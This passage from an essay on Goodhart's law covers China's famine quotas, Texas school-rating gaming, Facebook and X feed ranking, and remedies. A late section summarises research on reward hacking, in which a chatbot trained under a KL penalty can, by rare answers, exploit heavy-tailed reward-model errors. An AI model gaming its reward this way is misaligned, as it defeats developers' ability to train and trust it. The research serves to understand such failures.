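In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to outproduce Britain and achieve communism before the Soviet Union, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. The state already ran almost all farming. It had merged private farms into collectives, banned private stores of grain and set up communal kitchens to feed villagers. It wanted more grain to feed factory workers and trade for foreign machinery. The goal was a larger food supply, and the proxy was the yield local officials reported.

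The harm developed in stages:

1. From 1958 the central government gave most counties a target for grain yield. All the targets seem to have been unrealistically high, according to Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*.
2. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests. The government had recently purged officials it considered disloyal, so the survivors had good reason to look enthusiastic.
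3. The state expected more grain and demanded more. The share of the harvest it took rose by more than half between 1957 and 1959, although the 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller per person than the one before.
4. Around November, collectors took the state's quota from the village depots, and villagers had to live on what was left.
5. Early in 1960, communal kitchens that had been serving large meals suddenly had nothing left. Deaths peaked that spring.

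Starving villagers then ate seed and unripe crops and were too weak to farm properly, which helped shrink the next harvest further. The government didn't begin systematic relief until the summer of 1960, by which time many of the victims had died. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain back to the countryside.

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites death toll estimates ranging from 16.5 million to 45 million, including a well-known estimate of 30 million. The highest estimate covers a longer period, 1958 to 1962.

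### How much the false reports explain

Meng and colleagues calculate that the state's 1959 collection left rural China with enough grain, on average, for people to survive. About 2,300 kilocalories remained per person per day, nearly three times their estimate of what people needed to stay alive. People in some places must therefore have starved while those in others had enough. The death rate was also higher in regions that grew more food per person, which wasn't true in other years.

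They attribute this to how the state set its quotas. It took a larger share from fertile regions and fixed each region's quota in advance from past harvests, with little chance to adjust it if the crop failed. The table gives an invented example in kilograms of grain per person per year. The state plans to leave everyone 200 kg, but the harvest is 20% smaller than past harvests suggested. By Meng and colleagues' figures, an average villager needed about 82 kg to survive.

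| | Poor district | Fertile district | Fertile district whose officials exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest the state expects | 220 | 300 | 400 |
| Quota | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| Actual harvest | 176 | 240 | 240 |
| Left to eat | 156 | 140 | 40 |

The rigid quota leaves the fertile district with less food than the poor one, even when its officials report their grain output truthfully. If they exaggerate it, the district is left with half the food its people need to survive.

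Meng and colleagues estimate that rigid quotas of this kind explain 32 to 43% of the deaths. They calculated expected harvests from earlier production, so their mechanism would have operated even if every official had been honest, and their estimate doesn't measure the effect of false reports. The remaining 57 to 68% includes any deaths caused by false reports, as well as those from other causes, such as food wasted in the communal kitchens and the government's preference for feeding cities. An, Li and Yang, in *China's Great Leap Forward or Backward*, also blame the diversion of farm resources to industry, which reduced the harvest itself.

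None of these studies isolates the share of deaths due to false reports, and there may be no single correct figure. A rigid quota does much more damage when an official has exaggerated the harvest used to set it, so the quota and the false report can both cause the same death.

Liu and Zhou provide the most direct evidence about the targets. The government set them by location, so neighbouring counties on either side of a boundary could have different targets despite similar land and weather. Liu and Zhou compared such counties and found that the radical targets led to excessive procurement and then famine. Comparisons between different levels of pressure are rare for historical disasters.

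Evidence about officials' motives is weaker. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, one rank below. Alternate members had more to gain from promotion, and their provinces apparently handed over more grain and had about 1.1 extra deaths per thousand people. Kung and Chen concluded that political rank explained 16.83% of the excess death rate. But in 2023 the American Political Science Review, which had published the article, warned that possible errors made its core findings unreliable and that the original data were no longer available.

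In *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), Kung made a narrower comparison of officials just above and just below the line between alternate and full membership. The difference in grain procurement was three times as large as the average difference between all full and all alternate members. Ambition probably made some officials take more grain, since promotion depended on pleasing Mao, but the 16.83% figure is not reliable.

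The Great Leap Forward is a case of the strong form if we judge it by whether people had enough to eat. Grain production had grown almost every year from 1949 to 1957, so it is reasonable to assume that China would have avoided famine without the campaign. The effect of the yield targets alone is harder to isolate, because the government introduced them along with communal kitchens and a rush to industrialise. Without the targets, China might still have gone hungry in 1960, though probably with far fewer deaths.

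Later events suggest that the amount of pressure mattered. The procurement system stayed largely the same, but the share of the harvest it took fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965, and China has had no famine since. Lower quotas don't fully explain this, because later harvest failures were also milder.

### Teaching to the test

Texas began rating its schools on test results in 1993. By 2000, the share of pupils who passed the state's tenth-grade maths exam had risen from 57% to 78%. Supporters called this improvement the "Texas miracle".

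Scores rose partly for reasons other than learning. The state published the questions after each exam and changed the content little from year to year, so teachers could drill pupils on very similar questions. One analysis also found that the test got easier between 1995 and 1998.

Drilling for a test lowers learning only if it takes time from something more useful, such as science or algebra that the exam doesn't cover. A teacher might also concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark, because helping anyone else wouldn't change the school's rating. In both cases, scores would rise while some pupils learned less than they would have without the exam.

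Researchers often look for harm from test-score targets by giving pupils a second test on similar material with nothing at stake. Scores on the second test have sometimes barely moved while official scores rose sharply, which is the corruption of test scores that Campbell warned about. But a flat result on the second test suggests wasted effort rather than harm. A second maths test also can't detect damage to anything except maths, so tracking how the pupils fare as adults is a better check.

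### Texas pupils as adults

*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed 887,713 Texas pupils who started ninth grade between 1995 and 1999. The state gave each school one of four ratings, based mainly on the pass rate of its weakest group of pupils in its weakest subject. A school rated Low-Performing could lose its principal or even be closed. A school rated Recognized, the second-highest rating, gained prestige and sometimes a small bonus.

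The pass rate schools needed to avoid the lowest rating rose by five percentage points a year, from 25% in 1995 to 50% in 2000. A school where about 35% of the weakest group would pass was therefore safe in 1995 and in danger by 1997, even if its pupils were no different. Deming and colleagues estimated each school's risk in each year, then compared pupils who attended the same school when it was at risk and when it was safe. They counted every pupil under the first high school they attended, so a school couldn't improve its results in the study by pushing pupils out.

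Most of the effects were on pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade. The table shows how pressure changed their results.

| Outcome for low-scoring pupils | School at risk of the lowest rating | School close to a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | No clear change |
| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Advanced through maths courses | +0.07 courses | −0.11 courses |
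| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Only about 5% of low-scoring pupils earned a degree, so a gain of 1.3 percentage points is large for them. The loss of $748 is about 5% of what such pupils typically earned at 25. Deming and colleagues still found the harm when they estimated risk with a second method that also accounted for changes in each year's intake. They still found gains from avoiding a low rating too, but these were smaller for low-scoring pupils and spread more evenly across all pupils.

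Similar pressure had opposite effects because schools near the top could much more easily improve their pass rates by moving weak pupils into special education. Those pupils didn't count towards a school's rating and could graduate without passing the exam. Schools near the top had an average of only 114 pupils in a year group, most of whom were already passing. Schools at risk of the lowest rating had an average of 212, nearly half of whom had failed eighth-grade maths.

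The arithmetic of pass rates adds to the temptation. Suppose 76 of a school's 100 pupils pass and it needs 80%. It can teach four more pupils to pass, or exempt five who would fail, since 76 out of 95 is also 80%. If only 21 out of 100 pass and the school needs 25%, it can again teach four more, but it would have to exempt 16. Exempting a pupil is easier than teaching one to pass, but when the pass rate is low, a school needs many more exemptions to match the gain from teaching.

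Schools close to a high rating more than doubled the chance that a low-scoring pupil would newly enter special education. These pupils took less maths, and when Deming and colleagues accounted for special education, they no longer found harm to the pupils' later lives. This is strong evidence that special education placement explains the harm, but it isn't proof, because the pupils whom schools chose to exempt may have been falling behind in other ways.

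Teachers at schools avoiding the lowest rating seem to have taught more maths. The exam was basic, at roughly an eighth-grade level, so preparing for it probably gave weak pupils skills they needed. They later took more advanced courses that the exam didn't cover, and this extra coursework statistically accounts for nearly all of their gains in degrees and earnings.

Seeking a high rating left a school's low-scoring pupils worse off than in years when its rating was safe, which fits the strong version of Goodhart's law. There were fewer of these pupils than at struggling schools, and *When Does Accountability Work?*, in Education Next, reports that the gains and losses for low-scoring pupils roughly cancelled out across the state. But Texas rated every school in the study throughout, so the results can't show whether pupils would have been better off with no ratings.

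In *The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability*, Mansfield and Slichter (2026) estimate that a typical US programme, with high-stakes tests in seven grades, led pupils to complete 0.1 more years of education. Most of the estimated effects on their work and income as adults could be due to chance. Mansfield and Slichter also examined the skills people later used in their jobs and found no support for the fear that teaching to the test had done damage.

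South Carolina provides a second test at the level of individual schools. Eren, Figlio and colleagues (2023), in *School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency*, compared pupils at schools that narrowly received the state's lowest rating with pupils at schools that narrowly avoided it. The schools were otherwise alike, but those with the lowest rating faced the threat of a state takeover. In the published version, which Danelski (2025) describes in *School accountability yields long-term gains for students*, pupils at the lowest-rated schools were nearly 3 percentage points less likely to be arrested as adults. This is a 12% reduction in an outcome that exams can hardly measure and schools can't easily fake.

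The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The working paper estimated that arrests fell by 1.8 points. It also found less reliance on welfare, but that result is no longer statistically significant in the published version. As in Texas, the benefit appeared only at the bottom of the ratings. At the top, a lower rating had no clear effect on pupils' later lives.

### Why the damage differed

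The damage from a false figure depends on what else people use it to decide. An inflated harvest report was deadly, unlike a misrecorded waiting time in an English emergency department, because the state used the report to decide how much food to take. Placing a pupil in special education to improve a pass rate did harm in a similar way, though on a far smaller scale, because the school also used her placement to decide what it expected her to learn.

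It also matters who can check the figure. In China, the officials who reported the harvest also controlled the depots, and a weak central administration had few ways to find out what was in them. A Texas school couldn't simply announce its pass rate, because pupils had to sit a state exam. But the state couldn't easily check whether a pupil really needed special education, and schools exploited that. South Carolina allowed exemptions only under federal guidelines and kept revising its formula, which made its ratings harder to game. Eren and colleagues found little sign that schools there manipulated them.

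Pressure to meet the target also took resources away from the goal in China and directed some towards it in Texas. Grain that left a Chinese village couldn't feed the people who grew it, and the lost seed and labour reduced the next harvest too. Texas schools trying to avoid a low rating had to meet the target mostly by teaching, and they seem to have assigned more staff to remedial classes.

A government can also limit the damage if it learns of it early and is willing to act. Chinese officials who reported a poor harvest risked looking disloyal, and their false reports probably delayed relief. But missing information can't be the whole explanation. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) argues from state archives that the campaign's failure was obvious early and that officials deliberately ignored it.

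Officials in Texas heard bad news sooner, partly because disability groups were free to complain that the school ratings ignored pupils in special education. From 1999 the state counted these pupils' test scores in the ratings. *Included To Be Excluded* (Choi) compares schools that had many such pupils with schools that had few, before and after the change. Schools responded by excusing more of these pupils from the exam, starting with those who had the lowest past scores. Special education pupils' graduation rate fell by 0.7 percentage points, and their employment rate in their late twenties by 1.2 points, for every additional 10 percentage points in the share of a high school's pupils who were in special education.

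A rule meant to make schools pay attention to disabled pupils had left those pupils worse off than when their scores didn't count. In 2001 the state banned most of these exemptions but also introduced an alternative test that didn't affect the ratings, and schools could move their weakest pupils to it.

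## Ease of sharing and an informed public

Sohl-Dickstein's proxy for an informed, thoughtful and involved populace is how easily people can share and find ideas. He blames filter bubbles, conspiracy theories and tribalism on making this too easy. As with food, companies pursue a different proxy harder than the one he names.

Sharing is easier than it used to be. Anyone with a phone can pass a news story to hundreds of people for free. But social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, so from day to day they mainly optimise engagement, meaning clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. This is different from making sharing easy. A site could make sharing effortless and still show every post in order of arrival, or it could hold people's attention for hours with videos that nobody forwards.

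Each proxy therefore needs its own baseline. Researchers can test ease of sharing by removing shared posts from people's feeds, and engagement ranking by showing people the newest posts first. Paying people to leave a platform tests both at once, along with everything else the platform does.

### How a feed ranks posts

Ranking by engagement works roughly like this:

1. The platform gathers posts the user hasn't seen, from accounts the user follows and often from others too.
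2. A program trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, share it or keep watching it.
3. The program multiplies each of these chances by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results to give the post a score.
4. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.
5. The platform records what the user does next and uses it to improve the estimates.

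In April 2023, Twitter's program estimated how likely a user was to engage with a tweet in each of ten ways, including retweeting it and staying on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). None of these ten actions measures whether the user learned anything.

### Facebook's 2018 change

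In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the site would show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and news outlets. He wanted to encourage "meaningful social interactions" and expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company appeared to be replacing a poor proxy with a better one.

Facebook still had to turn "meaningful" into a number. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal used internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed to describe the scoring scheme. A like counted for 1 point, a reshare without added text for 5, and a substantial comment for 30. The table applies those weights to two invented posts.

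| | Report on the school budget | Post accusing the council of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user likes it | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a plain reshare | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of a substantial comment | 0.5% | 3% |
| Score if every action counts as 1 | 0.225 | 0.12 |
| Score with weights of 1, 5 and 30 | 0.45 | 1.15 |

With equal weights the budget report ranks first, but with Facebook's weights the accusation ranks far above it. Many of the comments on the accusation may come from people explaining that it is false, and the formula counts those too.

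According to the same documents, Facebook's researchers warned that false, abusive and violent posts were especially common among reshares, and that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people. Staff at one Polish party estimated that the change had raised the negative share of their posts from 50% to 80%. Their estimate has no comparison group, but it is a rare account of how a new weight affected the people writing posts. The Washington Post reported that Facebook later cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, after which users saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

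Facebook's owner, Meta, then went further and demoted news and political posts in general. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) studied this change in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, using more than five million posts from 40 news organisations. Results from Facebook in 2020 may therefore not describe the site today.

### What engagement ranking selects

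Milli and colleagues compared engagement ranking with no ranking for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. The political ones were more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24) and left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17). Users said they wanted to see tweets like the ranked ones very slightly more overall (by 0.06), but they wanted to see ones like the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18).

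If the goal is to show people political tweets they want to see, engagement ranking did worse than no ranking, which is an example of the strong form of Goodhart's law. For tweets in general, it did a little better than no ranking. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a misleading measure of what users thought of the feed's political tweets.

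Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, made a similar comparison after Twitter had become X. They recorded the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred users in 2023. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 27% in the chronological feed. Political activists supplied more of the ranked feed, at 27% compared with 22%. This looks like the draining mechanism described earlier. A feed has few places near the top, and reliable news is not part of the score, so more engaging posts take its place.

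It is less clear that hostile posts win attention because they are hostile. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that extremely partisan ones got no more than moderate political ones. This may be because the posts came from a feed that X had already ranked. The ranking probably kept out posts that nobody would react to, whether hostile or moderate.

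### Knowledge and involvement

The most direct test of Sohl-Dickstein's proxy comes from Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*. For three months around the 2020 US election, they removed every reshared post from the Facebook feeds of a randomly chosen group of users. Those users saw much less political news. They also saw less from untrustworthy sources, by nearly a third according to R Street's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*

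The users without reshares ended up knowing less about the news. This effect was clear among the participants, but the researchers are less sure that it would hold for all Facebook users. So making sharing harder reduced both people's exposure to bad sources and their knowledge of events, and whether the change looks like a success or a failure depends on which of these is measured.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) found the same conflict in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, when they paid people to leave the platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay away for one week, so that both groups experienced leaving.

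People who left Facebook for longer were worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations. That is nearly a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. They seemed slightly better at telling true claims from false rumours, by 0.042 standard deviations, but this result fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance. For example, fewer of them believed the election had involved millions of fraudulent ballots. Their overall knowledge was 0.033 standard deviations lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

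People's substitutes for Facebook explain some of this. Facebook may be a poor source of news, but most people who left didn't replace it with a newspaper. Users in the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. Those who left spent roughly eight more minutes a day on other social apps, two more on Instagram and only one more on news apps.

Engagement ranking seems to affect knowledge less than access does. In another experiment during the same election, researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports no significant change in what these users knew about the news or the election. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained almost half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources.

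That last figure may make Facebook's usual ranking look better than it was. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a reply to the study, points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds, so the comparison was partly with a ranking that Facebook didn't normally use.

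Adding news to people's feeds doesn't reliably inform them either. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five new rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. One ranking added posts from 95 credible news sources, which made up as much as 15% of the feed, but it had no significant effect on users' news knowledge. One possible reason is that the software worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones.

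*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, which covers all active American adults on both platforms, reports that the average user saw relatively little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, while a small group saw most of it. When researchers cut exposure to these sources by about 70% for several months, they found no measurable effect on people's attitudes, even among those who had been seeing the most. These findings cast doubt on the fear that many people see conspiracy theories and are persuaded by them. People who see a lot of conspiracy theories may seek them out because they already believe them.

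The strong form looks unlikely for knowledge. Using Facebook seems to make people somewhat better informed about events than leaving it does, and perhaps a little more likely to believe a few rumours. Leaving also reduced political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions, but it had no detectable effect on whether they voted. Whether signing more petitions makes someone a more involved citizen is debatable, and none of these experiments measured thoughtfulness.

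### How big filter bubbles are

A filter bubble is a feed in which the user rarely sees views they disagree with. Most people's feeds aren't like this. According to Iyer's summary of research on the 2020 election, about one Facebook user in five got more than three-quarters of what they saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups. Most of the content wasn't about politics, and posts linking to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw.

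Ranking also adds less to the bubble than people often suppose. In the chronological-feed experiment, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the ranked Facebook feed and 48.1% of the chronological one. Sources from the other side supplied 20.7% of the ranked feed and 18.7% of the chronological one. Ranking therefore increased the share from both sides and reduced the share from sources in the middle.

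Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' ranked feeds on X, compared with 5.4% in their chronological feeds. But the ranking also favoured activists from the user's own side, for both Democrats and Republicans.

Users' own choices are a large part of the explanation. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry than the engagement feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that gave people the political tweets they asked for might therefore isolate them from opposing views more than one that maximised engagement. But with only about 20 tweets to choose from, the researchers couldn't test whether users would have welcomed polite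 disagreement.

Political news, a small part of the feed, is the main exception. Liberals and conservatives on Facebook read clearly different stories, and they overlapped less in the stories they saw than in those available from their friends, pages and groups. So the idea of a bubble has some truth for political news.

Reducing people's exposure to like-minded sources didn't do much, either. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which users saw about a third less from such sources for three months. Most of the replacement content came from neutral sources rather than opposing ones, and none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably.

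### Polarisation

Tribalism is closest to what political scientists call affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Piccardi and colleagues tested whether hostile posts increase dislike of the opposing party. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and used a browser extension to rearrange their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party, and labelled the post hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts normally made up about a tenth of the feed. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down in some users' feeds and added more to others.

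People who saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. These opposite effects are good evidence that hostile posts cause some of the hostility.

This study compared X's normal feed with one that researchers had designed to be better, so it isn't evidence that the normal feed leaves people more polarised than they would otherwise have been. The warmth that users missed out on is an ideal loss. Gauthier and colleagues came closer to measuring an actual loss by randomly assigning 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. They found no effect on polarisation from switching the ranking on or off.

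The ranking did change some opinions. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on matters such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. They didn't become more attached to a party. Whether such a shift is harmful depends on one's politics, so the shift doesn't show whether the proxy did damage.

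Stray and colleagues tested five rankings meant to improve on the platforms' own. Among other things, these moved up compassionate or carefully reasoned posts, moved down insults, or showed posts likely to interest both parties. Taken together, they reduced polarisation slightly.

| Experiment | What changed | How long | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | No reshares on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
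| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook | 5 weeks longer than the control group | 0.031 standard deviations lower, possibly by chance |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer hostile posts on X | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
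| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on three platforms | Up to 6 months | 0.027 standard deviations lower |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Allcott and colleagues estimate a slightly larger effect than Stray and colleagues do, although only Stray and colleagues report a significant one. Allcott and colleagues set a stricter standard for significance because they were testing many outcomes. In an earlier study, published in 2020, Allcott and others paid people to leave Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants became less polarised on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Hostility between parties fell by 0.06 standard deviations, but this could again be due to chance.

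Social media therefore probably makes people slightly more polarised, but this isn't firmly established. Allcott and colleagues estimate that American polarisation has risen by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so an effect of 0.03 is equal to about a year and a half of that rise. The rise began about 25 years before Facebook existed, so social media can't have started it.

### Wellbeing

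Wellbeing isn't part of the goal in Sohl-Dickstein's example, so a loss of it would be a side effect rather than a reversal. The evidence of harm from using social media is most consistent for wellbeing. In the 2020 study, people who left Facebook for four weeks became happier by about 0.09 standard deviations. A later analysis of the 2020 election experiment found smaller gains, of 0.06 for leaving Facebook and 0.04 for leaving Instagram. All of these people were willing to leave for the money offered, and those who get the most from the platforms may have refused.

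Changing the feed has had less effect. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in wellbeing from turning X's ranking on or off. Piccardi and colleagues found that people shown fewer hostile posts felt 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but the difference had disappeared in a survey after the experiment. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, the new rankings had no effect on wellbeing and made people's reports of their time on the platforms slightly worse. This was mostly due to added news and posts that challenged political stereotypes, perhaps because they replaced posts people had wanted to see.

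The harm to wellbeing therefore seems to come more from time spent on the platforms than from how they order posts. Engagement ranking could still contribute, since it increases that time.

### What short experiments miss

All these experiments change what a few thousand people see while everyone else carries on as before. If a city paid a thousand drivers to give up their cars, it would learn how they managed without them, but they would still breathe the same dirty air. Similarly, someone who leaves Facebook still votes for politicians who tailor their messages to it, reads newspapers that seek clicks there and talks to friends who use it.

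The same problem affects the chronological feed when it is used as a baseline. Milli and colleagues point out that if ranking has led people to write angrier posts, the newest posts will be angrier too. Ranking also influences whom people follow. In the experiment on X, users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have shown 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who never switched.

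This could explain why turning the ranking on changed opinions and turning it off didn't. The users who turned it off kept following the accounts they had found through it, so they never returned to the feed they would have had without it. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The Facebook experiments that found no effect from a chronological feed had only turned the ranking off.

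These are good reasons not to treat a null result as proof that social media has done no harm. But they aren't evidence of harm, and some of the effects that the studies miss may be good. If a whole country lost Facebook, more people might go back to newspapers, or local campaigns might lose their only cheap way to reach people.

The natural baseline for judging ease of sharing is a public that gets its news from newspapers, broadcasters and neighbours. No experiment on individual users can recreate that, so a better test would compare whole communities that got social media at different times. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin did this for mental health in a 2022 study. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, and students' mental health worsened after it reached their college, compared with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. The same method could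 test for effects on knowledge or polarisation, but only with records from those early years, because hardly any community is still without social media.

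## How to choose a remedy

Sohl-Dickstein borrows six remedies from machine learning: a better proxy, penalties, randomness, stopping early, less capability and more capability. A decision-maker would probably try them in about that order, since changing a target is usually easier than changing what an organisation can do. Sohl-Dickstein suggests what each remedy might look like in society, as ideas to think about and without evidence, but people have tried measures similar to several of his examples.

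### A better proxy

In machine learning, improving a proxy often means using training examples closer to the cases the model will face. Gao and colleagues' reward models were more reliable when they were larger or were trained on more comparisons.

Remedies have had mixed results outside machine learning. Facebook users saw less misinformation after the company stopped rewarding "angry" reactions. But when Texas began counting special education pupils in its school ratings, schools excused more of them from the exam, and those pupils did worse as adults. Removing a reward for something harmful may be safer than adding a new measure, because it gives people nothing new to game, but two cases are weak evidence for this.

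Neth considers a more ambitious version in which someone keeps changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed how this could work in their model. At each step, the proxy covers only the feature where extra resources would currently do the most good and the one where they would do the least, while the others stay fixed. The table applies this to the content site described earlier, where the squares of the four features can't add up to more than 100.

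| Round | Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | Revenue, diversity | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
| 2 | Engagement, well-being | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| 3 | Revenue, engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The site reaches the best possible total, whereas a fixed proxy of revenue and engagement reduced the total to 14.1. But someone has to measure all four features, know how much each contributes to the goal, and hold two of them steady in every round. Neth points out that anyone who could measure everything would have little reason to use a proxy.

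For AI systems, Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy while the system runs. The designer could comment on the system's actions, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They do not say when this would prevent a catastrophe, because their theorems cover only a proxy fixed in advance.

### Penalties and friction

Machine-learning researchers often add a penalty for large parameter values, which discourages a model from fitting its data in extreme ways. Sohl-Dickstein notes that almost any penalty for being unusual helps, even if it doesn't target the bad behaviour directly. One of his social examples is a court fee that grows with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation files. If one lawsuit cost £10, a hundred would cost £100,000.

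Penalties can work well. In the traffic simulation described earlier, penalising the cars for straying from human driving turned a disastrous result into one better than the baseline. Developers similarly train chatbots to maximise reward minus a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved from the starting model. They hope the reward model will be accurate enough on answers the starting model might have given.

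Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. The trained model can leave nearly all its answers unchanged and very occasionally give one to which the reward model mistakenly gives an enormous reward. The average reward then rises sharply, while the KL divergence from the original model barely changes.

To raise its average reward by 10 in this way, a model could earn a mistaken reward of 1,000 once in every 100 answers, or 1,000,000 once in every 100,000. The KL depends on how rarely the starting model would have given such an answer. In the table, the starting model's chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³ with power-law errors and *e*^−*t* with exponential errors.

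| Mistaken reward | How often the trained model earns it | KL, power-law errors | KL, exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When errors follow a power law, the model can make the KL divergence arbitrarily small by exploiting rarer and larger errors, so even a very heavy penalty doesn't prevent the exploitation. When errors are exponential, exploiting them always requires a KL divergence of about 10.

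A useless model can score very well, but training might not find it. Kwa and colleagues think failure is more likely if developers cap the KL divergence at a fixed level. Once a model reaches the cap, training can exploit larger errors in the reward only by sacrificing something else, and sacrificing improvements to the model's ordinary answers loses the least reward.

They also tested two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores mostly followed something like a bell curve. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. If a chatbot gave the best of these texts as 1% of its replies, its KL would be above 13 and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, so the trick doesn't seem to work on these models. But both models are old, and nobody can search every possible text.

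A light tail isn't enough to make the penalty safe either. Gao and colleagues found that performance on the goal fell as optimization increased. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in such cases depend on the goal, and they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

Developers can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward. Programs that learn Atari games often limit every change in score to between −1 and 1. But capping can make the proxy worse. A share-trading program with a capped reward would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

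WhatsApp has tried friction on a far larger scale. The company spent six months testing a limit of 20 chats per forwarded message, or five in India, before extending its limits worldwide (Owen, 2019). In April 2020 it cut the limit from five chats to one for messages already forwarded many times (*WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation*, MIT Technology Review, 2020). Within three weeks the company told reporters that the number of these messages had fallen by 70% (9to5Google, 2020).

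A limit on forwarding will almost certainly reduce forwarding. The figure doesn't show that people believed fewer false things, and it comes from a before-and-after comparison early in a pandemic. Progress toward the goal is also unusually hard to check because the messages are encrypted. Poynter (2018) noted that even WhatsApp can't see where a given item is spreading.

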